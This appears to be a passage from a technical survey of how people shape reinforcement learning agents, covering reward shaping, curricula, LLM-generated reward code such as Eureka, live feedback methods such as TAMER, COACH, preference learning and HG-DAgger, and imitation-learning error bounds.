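The guarantee covers only the best policy, not how quickly an agent will find it. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal in centimetres and γ is 0.97, an arm that stays still 10 cm away gets a bonus of 0.97 × (−10) + 10 = 0.3 at every step. The bonuses still cancel over a whole attempt, but an agent early in training might learn to linger. Any fault in the original reward also remains, including the omission of things people want.

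Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that an agent that starts with its value estimates set from the potential makes the same updates as one that starts without them and receives the shaping bonus. The potential is in effect a human prior, because the designer writes down a guess about how good each state is before practice begins. Klassen points out that if the guess were perfect, the values left to learn would all be zero. In a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time, for example, a goal eight squares away should take about ten moves, so a reasonable potential is −10.

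*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping with direct shaping in robot locomotion. Direct shaping rewards the robot at every moment for how well it matches a target, while potential-based shaping rewards it for improving the match.

People can also correct a bad reward while the agent trains. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that went round in circles in a racing game, and suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented this. Someone would have to notice the circling to give that feedback, whereas potential-based shaping rules out the incentive to circle before training starts.

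### Choosing the order and range of practice

A curriculum orders tasks so that an agent can use what it learned on easier ones for harder ones. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a curriculum to teach a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin.

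After both stages of training, the hand spun the pen for many cycles in a row. The policy from the first stage alone didn't complete one cycle, and neither did a policy trained on spinning from scratch. All three used the same reward function, so the reward cannot explain the difference. The first stage probably helped because an agent that can already turn the pen is much more likely to reach the next orientation in the sequence.

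People chose these two stages. Salimans and Chen used a more automatic curriculum for their video-game agent, whose starting point moved back along a recording of a person playing as the agent improved. This approach may save a designer from guessing when each stage should end. It wouldn't have helped Ma and colleagues choose the first stage of pen spinning, though, and they didn't compare their order of stages with one generated by a program.

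The designer must also choose how much the practice conditions vary. In domain randomisation, a simulator draws new physical or visual properties for each attempt, such as an object's weight, the friction of a table or the lighting. The agent looks for a policy that does well on average over these draws:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

Here ξ is one set of properties, p(ξ) is the designer's choice of how often each set occurs, and J_ξ(π) is the policy's expected return under it. The human knowledge is in p. If a designer knows that a real table's friction coefficient lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent can practise across that range without anyone measuring the table. A range from 0.1 to 2 would be a safer guess but might teach the agent to move slowly on every surface.

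In the pilot experiment with DAPG, success fell from over 95% to 69% when the strip of table where the balls started was widened from 0.3 m to 0.5 m, which shows the harm of training on too narrow a range of starting positions. If the balls were spread evenly and the wider strip included the original one, 60% of them started in the original strip. Success on the rest was then at most about 30%, so the policy did much worse outside its training range than the overall 69% suggests.

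### What people see that a blank agent does not

An environment can contain helpful cues that an agent cannot use. In a platform game, a person who sees a key, a door and some spikes can guess what to do, but an untrained network receives only coloured pixels.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps people. They built a game where the player collects a key, avoids spikes and enemies, and reaches a door. They then made versions that hid particular cues but kept the same rules, reward and shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

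The team also trained an agent with a curiosity bonus that encouraged it to explore. The original game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so this agent played a smaller one.

| What the researchers changed | People's average time | People's average deaths | Agent's practice on the smaller game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 min | 3.3 | About 4 million actions |
| Objects became plain blocks, hiding what they were | 4.3 min | 11.1 | No significant change |
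| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 min | 13.7 | Not tested |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 min | 20.2 | No significant change |
| Textures hid where one could walk or climb | 4.7 min | 10.7 | No significant change |
| Platforms and ladders also stopped looking alike | 7.6 min | 14.8 | Nearly twice as much |
| Normal-looking ladders needed an unusual key sequence | 3.6 min | 6 | Not tested |
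| All the visual object cues disappeared together | 20 min | 40 | Not tested |

People slowed down most when they could not use general knowledge, such as the idea that a distinct object is worth visiting or that similar things behave alike. Knowing what a key is for helped less. When Dubey and colleagues turned the game on its side or reversed the arrow keys, players took about 3 minutes to finish. Many people gave up on the version with all object cues hidden, even after the pay rose from $1 to $2.25, so 20 minutes may understate its difficulty.

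The agent depended on only one cue in the table, visual similarity. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image. The engineer who chose this network had therefore already given the agent a prior. The agent's figures are averages over five successful runs, so they measure how long success took and are less informative about how often the agent failed.

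The agents in this 2018 experiment started with no prior knowledge. ERA and similar systems start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text what keys and doors are usually for. Making an object look like a key could help such an agent, although it did not help the agents in the experiment.

Human assumptions can mislead too. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess. Reaching her ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

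### Reward code written by language models

Reward design usually takes several tries. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were less than optimal. A designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the code. The finished reward is an offline human prior for the last training run, but its author may have spent weeks revising it in response to earlier policies, and a count of the human time in the final run would miss that work.

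*Eureka* hands most of this loop to GPT-4. For each task:

1. People supply a written description of the task, the code that defines the environment's state and actions, and a fitness function, which scores a trained policy.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
3. A simulator trains an agent with each candidate that runs, and the fitness function scores the results.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate and a record of how each part of its reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revisions.
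5. The search runs for five rounds. The team repeated it five times from the beginning and kept the best reward.

This amounts to 400 candidates per task. GPT-4 responds to the policies, but the human input stays fixed, so it is still a prior.

*Eureka* matched or beat the rewards supplied with the tasks on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%). On the nine tasks where Ma and colleagues tested this, removing the record of the reward's parts lowered the average score by 28.6%, so it helped to know why a reward failed as well as how it scored.

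The comparison favored the expert rewards in one respect, because the team kept training settings that others had tuned for them. But *Eureka* had the large advantage of trying hundreds of candidate rewards and choosing among them with the same fitness function used to score the final result. The experiment shows that a language model with this much search can beat a finished expert reward, but not whether it would beat an expert who also had 400 tries.

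When *Eureka* started from the human reward, it did better on every task tested than the human reward alone or *Eureka* without it. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers are good at knowing which quantities matter but worse at combining them.

Lee and colleagues' system, RDA (Reward Design Agent), adds a visual check. GPT-5 splits the written instruction into smaller steps, analyzes videos of the trained policies, describes what went wrong and revises the reward code. In one run, a humanoid pushed a package with its torso, although one of GPT-5's steps called for both hands. The system then changed the code to reward forward motion only while both hands touched the package.

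The table gives average results. Another model, GPT-4.1, used videos to score how well each policy followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Instruction score, tabletop | Success, 4 humanoid tasks | Instruction score, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's human-written reward | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| *Eureka* | 87% | 0.87 | Slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
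| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

The systems shared a language model, training settings and computing budget, so RDA's higher instruction scores come from its changes to the loop. On two of the tasks, adding the video analysis alone raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.82. However, a language model both guided and judged RDA, and people might score the videos differently. Nobody revised the human-written rewards for these experiments, so 8% is not a fair measure of what an engineer could achieve on the humanoid tasks.

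On the same two tasks, RDA's success rose from 20% with one candidate per round to 100% with eight, but each candidate needs its own training run, so more search takes more compute. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids these training runs by having a model revise the robot's control code after a single attempt, but its peak performance is lower where large-scale reinforcement learning would help. It also describes DrEureka, an extension of *Eureka* that automates domain randomisation.

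Other successors make more use of rewards found earlier in the search. *R^2E* (2026) keeps a pool of the best rewards so far, because *Eureka* starts each round from only the previous one and can lose a better reward found earlier. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidates in a tree, so that the language model can return to an earlier branch or combine parts of several good rewards. *RF-Agent* still needs people to supply a task description, code for the observations and a measure of success.

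*MAPL* (2026), which concerns legged robots, says that language-model rewards still require substantial manual tuning to work reliably on complex tasks. Reward code also needs numerical inputs, such as the distance between a card and a slot. A simulator can report that distance exactly, but a real robot has to estimate it from cameras or do without it.

In simulated tasks where the agent saw only images, the hand-written and GPT-5 rewards in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) used the arm's own position and the initial layout of the workspace, so they couldn't follow an object after it moved. When the object's position was available, GPT-5's rewards gave the fastest learning on manipulation tasks, ahead of simple distance rules written by people. On locomotion tasks, GPT-5's rewards led to slower learning than the hand-written ones. All these tests also used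 a correction learned from a scripted teacher's preferences, so the results don't show how the rewards would rank on their own.

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing *Eureka*'s automatic report with a person's written comments. The person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what should change, and GPT-4 then rewrote the reward. Twenty users watched videos of the resulting policy and the original *Eureka* policy, and a large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower. Because the comments responded to the agent's behaviour, they count as online human feedback over the course of the project, but each one took effect only when a new reward was ready for training.

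## How does a person teach an agent while it is learning?

The comments people gave *Eureka* took effect only when another training run began. Other kinds of feedback change the agent within a single run, sometimes within a second. These kinds differ in how much information they carry and what skills they require.

| Signal | What it tells the learner | What the teacher must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
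| Evaluative feedback | How good the recent behaviour was, but not what would have been better | Judge behaviour quickly, on a fairly steady scale |
| Preference comparison | Which of two clips was better, but not by how much or at which moment | Recognise the better clip, with little time pressure |
| Intervention | That the policy was going wrong, and one way to continue | Notice trouble early and control the robot well enough to get out of it |

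### Scoring behaviour as it happens

One way to use a person's scores is to give them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as rewards. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that this wastes what the person knows. After a reward, an agent has to work out which earlier actions led to it. But a trainer who presses "bad" as a robot tilts a memory card has already thought ahead to the card jamming, so the score applies to the tilt itself.

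Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's score for an action in a state. It repeats three steps:

1. Collect the score h that the trainer has given since the last action.
2. If h is not zero, move the prediction for that action towards h.
3. Observe the new state and take the action with the highest predicted score.

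TAMER doesn't add up future scores or use a reward from the environment. It also ignores silence, because a silent trainer may be satisfied or may have looked away.

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can still explore, because the trainer's criticism leads it to try other actions. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for moving left and 0.2 for moving right. The agent moves left, the trainer gives −1, and an update moves the prediction for left 40% of the way to −1, which lowers it to −0.1. Next time the agent moves right. This works only if the trainer can tell that left was a poor choice. If she doesn't know that a better action exists, the agent may never try it.

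Trainers don't need to be able to program or do the task themselves. Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers practised for about ten minutes and then taught for about fifteen. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes an earlier Tetris agent that cleared over 50 lines on average by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best agents of the time that learned alone. Because those agents had no trainer, the result shows the value of human help, but not the value of giving it during training. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method to high-dimensional states.

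TAMER treats a score as a fixed property of an action in a state, which the virtual-dog experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* contradicts. On a scale from −50 to 50, people's scores for the same step averaged 9.8 after bad behaviour and −18.3 after passable behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, who ran the experiment, therefore built COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) on the idea that a score resembles an advantage:

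$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

V(s) is the expected return from state s under the agent's current policy, and an action's advantage is its expected return minus V(s). Suppose three ways of approaching a slot lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst approach, the middle one has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent nearly always takes the best approach, the middle one has an advantage of about −1 and the best has an advantage of about 0. A teacher who gives feedback based on advantage can therefore praise the middle approach early, criticise it later and stop commenting once the agent reliably takes the best one.

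COACH changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here f is the person's score and α is the step size. DAPG's update for practice has the same form, but DAPG has to estimate the advantage, which COACH takes from the person.

A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds needs a way to apply one score from a teacher to many decisions. COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent gradients in which older ones fade by a factor λ at each step. On a small wheeled robot, the teacher could reward one moment or nearly the whole lesson, because λ depended on the score. For scores of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so a decision lost half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. For a score of +4, λ was 0.9999, so losing half took almost four minutes.

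With COACH, one of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. In one, it had to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, but its lessons about the cylinder made it forget some of what it had learned about the ball, and it drifted off course. The other required the trainer to reward a long run of past actions at once, which TAMER doesn't allow. In a separate test of forgetting, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. The single small reward was lower than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER reduced its estimate of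 the reward for staying still, whereas COACH makes an action more likely after any positive score. Both methods received live scores on the same robot, so the difference in results probably comes from the learning rule, although the teacher was a co-author and used strategies that suited COACH.

People's scores match advantages only loosely. People who saw the dog behave passably in every episode gave its last attempt −18.3, even though it was no worse than usual and so had an advantage near zero. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback really is an advantage. They proposed an episodic version and proved that it converges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw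 pixels in the game Minecraft.

### A score at every step

Buttons offer only a few values, and pressing them can distract the trainer. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, had people hover a mouse over a window instead, which gave a continuous score at every decision. The scale ran from −1 to 1, according to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a later method that combines this kind of real-time feedback with preference-based learning. GUIDE adds the score to the task's own reward:

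$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + f_t$$

While the person scores, a neural network learns to predict the scores. It takes over when the person leaves, so training can continue.

Fifty adults with no training in the tasks each gave ten minutes of feedback per game, and the agents then trained automatically for another ten minutes. In two maze games, finding treasure and chasing an opponent, the agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of the same algorithm without human feedback. They also reached that algorithm's level of performance in half the time. In a bowling game, the methods performed about equally.

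GUIDE also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points on the maze games, with the same amount of human time. But GUIDE used the task's reward, Deep TAMER didn't, and the two had different learning rules, so the result doesn't show that giving feedback with a mouse is better than using buttons.

Zhang and colleagues trained some agents with a reward that experts designed before training, which encouraged exploring until the target came into view and then getting closer. They treated the results as an upper bound, and the agents taught by the 15 people with the best cognitive-test scores came closer to it than the average agent did. Much of GUIDE's benefit may therefore come from frequent rewards, which people can sometimes write in advance. Live scores are more attractive when nobody knows how to write such a reward.

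Adding a person's scores to the reward can also make the agent go in circles, like the bicycle, if the person praises progress but ignores retreats. Earlier studies cited by MacGlashan and colleagues found such loops. TAMER avoids them by ignoring future scores. In GUIDE's maze games, the agent loses 1 point per step, so if the person's scores are added unscaled, even constant praise can only cancel that loss.

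### Choosing the better of two clips

A preference comparison avoids asking people for a number. The learner still needs a reward, though, and the Bradley-Terry model connects the two. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the reward model predicts for two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the predicted returns for the first and second clips are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Training minimises −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. This loss is 0.31 if they chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a less expected choice changes the reward model more.

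People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. When an answer contradicts a predicted reward difference of 10, this change reduces the loss from 10 to about 3, so a single mistake distorts the model less.

Their system runs three processes in parallel:

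1. The policy practises and uses reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward.
2. A program selects pairs of clips from the policy's attempts. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the policy receives the updated model.

The program trains several reward models at once and asks a person about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most, on the assumption that those answers will be informative. This was a rough guess, and on some tasks random pairs worked better.

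On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training with the real reward. People took three to five seconds per comparison, and they could judge behaviour they would struggle to demonstrate. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons.

The same study also tested timing directly. One version of the system collected comparisons throughout training, and another collected them only at the start. In both versions a program answered according to the true reward, so the signal and the teacher's consistency were the same. Collecting comparisons only at the start worked poorly. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Timing mattered here because the teacher judged only early clips, which didn't cover the states the policy reached as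 it improved.

Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn mostly from fresh practice, because a changing reward model makes old data misleading, but these algorithms require a lot of practice. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reuses old practice by correcting its rewards. For example, if an early reward model gave a stored movement 0.8 and the model gives it 0.1 after more comparisons, PEBBLE replaces the 0.8 with 0.1. It updates every stored step this way each time the reward model changes, without the person having to judge anything again.

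PEBBLE also postpones the first questions. A new agent flails at random, and it is hard for anyone to say which of two flailing clips is better. So the agent first explores with a bonus for reaching states far from those already in its buffer:

$$r^{\text{explore}}(s) = \ln \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

Here s_k is the k-th nearest stored state. This gives the teacher more varied behaviour to compare.

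PEBBLE used 1,400 comparisons made by a program to match the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method didn't match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. On a four-legged walking task, correcting the stored rewards helped PEBBLE substantially, and exploring first helped further. In that test the signal and its timing stayed the same, so the improvement came from how the learner explored and used the answers.

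### Taking control

A person can intervene to supply a better action, instead of scoring or comparing the agent's behavior and leaving it to find one by itself. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person decides when to intervene.

An older method, DAgger, tosses a weighted coin at every moment to decide whether the person or the policy controls the machine. It records what the person wanted to do either way. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this spoils the recordings. A driver who turns the wheel and feels no response may turn it further, and the policy then learns to oversteer. HG-DAgger gives the driver uninterrupted control:

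1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning on demonstrations.
2. Let it act until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation.
3. The person takes over, returns the machine to safety and hands back control. Record only the actions from this period.
4. Add them to the demonstrations, retrain the policy and repeat.

The team tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started with a policy trained on 10,000 recorded actions and then received roughly 10,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. On a real car with simulated obstacles, each policy drove about a kilometre. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers caution that this test was too small to be conclusive.

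The comparison with cloning keeps the number of recorded actions nearly constant and changes when people supplied them, though that number excludes the time people spent watching. HG-DAgger's advantage probably comes from recording recoveries in places the policy reached.

The moment when a person takes over can also help identify dangerous states. HG-DAgger trains several networks and records how much their commands differ each time the person steps in. The average over the last quarter of interventions becomes the danger threshold. In simulation, collisions were about 12 times as frequent when the car started in states above the threshold as when it started below it.

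### Three uses of one correction

Suppose a policy commands an arm to move 3 mm right, and the operator takes over and moves it 2 mm left. HG-DAgger trains its policy to imitate the operator and move 2 mm left in that state. HIL-SERL stores the operator's movement and its result as experience, and its critics estimate how useful the movement was. OHP-RL, released in May 2026, also stores the 3 mm movement that the operator replaced and learns that 2 mm left was preferable.

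It does this by adding a preference term to reinforcement learning's usual objective:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \beta(s)\left(\lVert a-a_p\rVert - \lVert a-a_w\rVert\right)$$

Here a is the policy's current command, a_p is the operator's and a_w is the rejected one. Taking right as positive, a_p is −2 and a_w is 3. If β is 1, a command of 1 mm right has a loss of 3 − 2 = 1, and copying the operator exactly has a loss of 0 − 5 = −5. Moving 4 mm left also has a loss of −5, so along this line the preference term rules out the wrong direction without requiring the exact distance. Behaviour cloning would penalise the 4 mm command for differing from the operator's.

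The gate β(s) controls how strongly the preference counts. In states where someone intervened, its target rises when the critic values the operator's action above the policy's latest one, and falls as the policy catches up:

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,a)\right)}}$$

If the critic gives the two actions values of 0.8 and 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the two values are equal, the target is 0.5. Training also pushes β towards zero in states from the policy's own practice, which stops a correction from spreading to states where nobody objected.

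The methods were compared on a real arm, along with SILRI, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the operator. The table gives success rates after training, when the arm ran without human help.

| Use of corrections | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate (HG-DAgger) | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| Store as experience (HIL-SERL) | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Store and imitate (SILRI) | 100% | 46% | 66% |
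| Store and read as a preference (*OHP-RL*) | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Every method learned from live interventions, so timing doesn't explain the differences in their results. These probably come from how each method used the corrections, although the amount of human work also varied because operators intervened less as a policy improved. OHP-RL has a large lead on the ball task, but its two-point lead over SILRI on the sandbag task is too small to mean much, especially as the paper doesn't report the number of trials.

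Preferences alone didn't work well. Removing the reinforcement learning objective from OHP-RL's policy update cut its success rate on the bell task from 100% to 34%. HACO, an older method that learns from interventions without the task's reward, reached at most 6% success on any task.

In a further test on the sandbag, the operators only moved the arm out of danger, not towards the goal. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. Treating a correction as a preference may therefore suit teachers who can spot a bad movement but can't demonstrate a very good one.

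### Delay, inconsistency and fatigue

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, so their scores can reward the wrong action. For a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds, that delay spans 6 to 24 decisions. In the wheeled-robot tests, TAMER spread each score over this whole period, while COACH applied it to the decision six steps earlier and let the eligibility trace cover older ones. GUIDE moved scores back by one second in the mazes and two in bowling, after the researchers had tried the games themselves. The same shift can't suit everyone. In the chasing game, people with better reflexes tended to train better agents, perhaps because their scores were applied closer to the right actions.

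Comparisons largely avoid the problem because each answer refers to specific clips. Interventions pair each command with the right state, but if the operator takes over late, recording starts after the original mistake. A policy trained with HG-DAgger may then learn to recover from a skid but not to brake before the bend. OHP-RL may also store a harmless command as the rejected one, because the harmful command came a second earlier. Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly.

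Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. On simulated robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores even when the scores were perfectly accurate ones from a program, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. People's comparisons on those tasks ranged from half as useful as the program's comparisons to equally useful. In GUIDE, people who did better on the cognitive tests, particularly those involving mental rotation and fitting shapes together, tended to train better agents.

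Fatigue is hard to detect because a tired trainer and a satisfied one may both stop giving feedback. Trainers give fewer scores as learning goes on, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that either explanation could apply. TAMER and COACH handle this fairly well because neither learns from silence. GUIDE takes a score at every step, so a tired person who leaves the mouse still may keep praising whatever the agent does. People comparing clips can take a break, but an operator guarding a moving robot can't. None of these experiments measured fatigue separately, so its effect on learning is uncertain. It could matter most for methods such as RLIF, which penalise the agent only when someone intervenes, because the agent receives no penalty for a mistake that a tired operator misses.

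## What does theory say about when live teaching needs less data?

Kelly and colleagues compared driving policies that had each learned from about the same number of recorded actions, and the actions from live interventions seemed more useful. Theorists can explain this advantage, and they have also found conditions under which it should disappear. Most of their results concern imitation learning, in which the agent learns from a teacher's actions and never sees a reward. In both demonstrations and live teaching, the teacher supplies the right action for a state, but the states come from the teacher's own attempts in demonstrations and from the learner's attempts in live teaching.

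### How small errors grow

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the teacher visits. Over a whole attempt, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After a mistake the policy may be somewhere the teacher never went, so the rest of the attempt could cost up to T. The excess cost Δ, which is the cost beyond what the teacher would have incurred, is therefore at most Tε times T:

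$$\Delta \le T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses the problem that the bound identifies.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a more exact sum for a policy that is completely lost after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and it leaves T−t+1 steps to lose:

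$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$$

With ε = 0.001, the policy loses an average of 4.9 steps on a 100-step task and 18.8 on a 200-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because a mistake becomes about twice as likely and wastes about twice as many steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the policy loses an average of 37 steps. A policy that made mistakes at the same rate but recovered immediately would lose an average of 1.

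Ross and Bagnell also built a task on which a policy with error rate ε accumulates a loss of order T²ε. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves this task perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows how much harm an error rate of ε can do, but not that cloning would produce a policy with that error rate.

### DAgger asks about the learner's own states

DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects the missing labels in rounds:

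1. The teacher performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The policy makes its own attempts. In some versions the teacher still controls a fraction of the steps, which shrinks each round.
3. The teacher gives the right action for every state the attempts visited.
4. A new policy trains on all the data so far, and the loop returns to step 2.
5. At the end, the learner keeps whichever policy did best on validation data.

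To see why this helps, imagine a learner that acts for the first t steps and then hands over to the teacher. Moving the handover one step later adds cost only if the learner picks a wrong action at that step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the teacher handles everything after it. If ε is now the learner's error rate in the states it reaches *by itself*, moving the handover all the way from the first step to the last adds at most

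$$\Delta \le uT\varepsilon$$

With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 2, this bound is 2, while the bound for cloning is 100. Both numbers are upper bounds, so they don't show that DAgger needs a fiftieth of the data. The bound for cloning is uninformative here, because 100 is the worst possible result for any attempt. The two error rates also refer to different states, and a half-trained policy may reach states where the right action is hard to learn.

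Ross and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger itself adds a constant to the bound. In it, ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, so more rounds won't help if no available policy can copy the teacher on those states. The guarantee also requires on the order of uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, assuming unlimited attempts per round and a strongly convex loss. With only a few attempts per round, it requires on the order of u²T² rounds, or about 40,000 for the 100-step task in this example, ignoring constants.

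How much the two bounds differ depends on u. If the memory-card robot tilts the card and the teacher can straighten it in two steps, u is about 2. If the robot drops the card somewhere it can't reach, u is close to T and the two bounds are the same. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with three tiny tasks, comparing how far each method's performance falls short of the teacher's. Where the teacher can recover in one step, cloning can still have a performance gap of order T²ε, because the demonstrations contain no recoveries. Where recovery takes k steps, DAgger's gap is of order kTε. Where nobody can recover, any method's gap can be as large as order T²ε. In that last case, according to *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), a learner would have to cut its error rate by a factor of about T to reduce the gap to order Tε.

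### From error rates to numbers of episodes

These bounds assume a given error rate and don't show how much teaching is needed to reach it. Rajaraman and colleagues worked this out for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the teacher may follow a different rule at every time step. After N demonstrations from a teacher who always takes the same action in a given state at a given time, cloning has an expected excess cost of order |S|T²/N at most. No method can improve on this for every task, even if the learner practises for N episodes and asks the teacher about every state it visits. The hard tasks include a bad state that is impossible to leave, so a live teacher's advice there doesn't help.

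Knowing exactly how the environment responds to actions reduces the T² scaling to T^(3/2). An accurate simulator provides this knowledge and is a human prior, so a prior can remove some of the compounding of errors without live teaching.

Real teachers can often recover, however. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, therefore assumed that one wrong action costs at most u if the teacher acts correctly afterwards. (They write μ for u and call the property μ-recoverability.) The expected excess costs then separate:

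| | Order of the excess cost after N episodes |
|---|---|
| Teacher answers during the learner's attempts | u\|S\|T/N |
| Learner has only recorded demonstrations | \|S\|T²/N |

The live figure is the best possible once N is at least |S|T. The offline figure is a worst case for tasks with at least three states and at least T actions. The tasks that produce this worst case have a bad state with only one action that leads out. The teacher never enters that state, so no demonstration shows the action, and with 100 actions to choose from, a guess will probably fail. A live learner can enter the bad state, ask the teacher what to do, and remember the answer.

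Unlike DAgger's original bound, this result concerns how much data is needed. With T = 100 and u = 2, live teaching needs about a fiftieth as many episodes in the worst case, ignoring constants. But in each live episode the teacher must label the states the learner visits, which may be more work than performing the task.

In the theorem, this saving comes from which states are labelled. Live teaching is the usual way to get labels in the states the learner itself reaches, but there are others. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, mention that adding noise while collecting demonstrations can also reduce compounding errors. The noise pushes the teacher off course, so the demonstrations include some recoveries before the learner has practised.

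### When cloning catches up

In the tasks above, the teacher's rule for step 3 may have nothing to do with the rule for step 4. Most neural policies use the same weights at every step, so each demonstration provides many examples of one rule. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this changes the comparison. For n demonstrations, their bound for behaviour cloning is

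$$\Delta \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. (A lost reward counts as a cost.) The result requires three things:

- The learner minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the loss L_BC that behaviour cloning used earlier.
- The teacher is deterministic, so the same state at the same time step always gets the same action.
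- The learner can represent the teacher's policy exactly.

T doesn't appear in the formula, but the bound can still depend on it through R, if every step earns a reward, or through |Π|, if each step has its own policy. Suppose the learner chooses among a million policies, the only reward is 1 for success, and δ is 0.05. The bound is then about 140/n, so 1,400 demonstrations keep the loss in success rate to at most about 10 percentage points, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 1,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to T, which is still slower than T².

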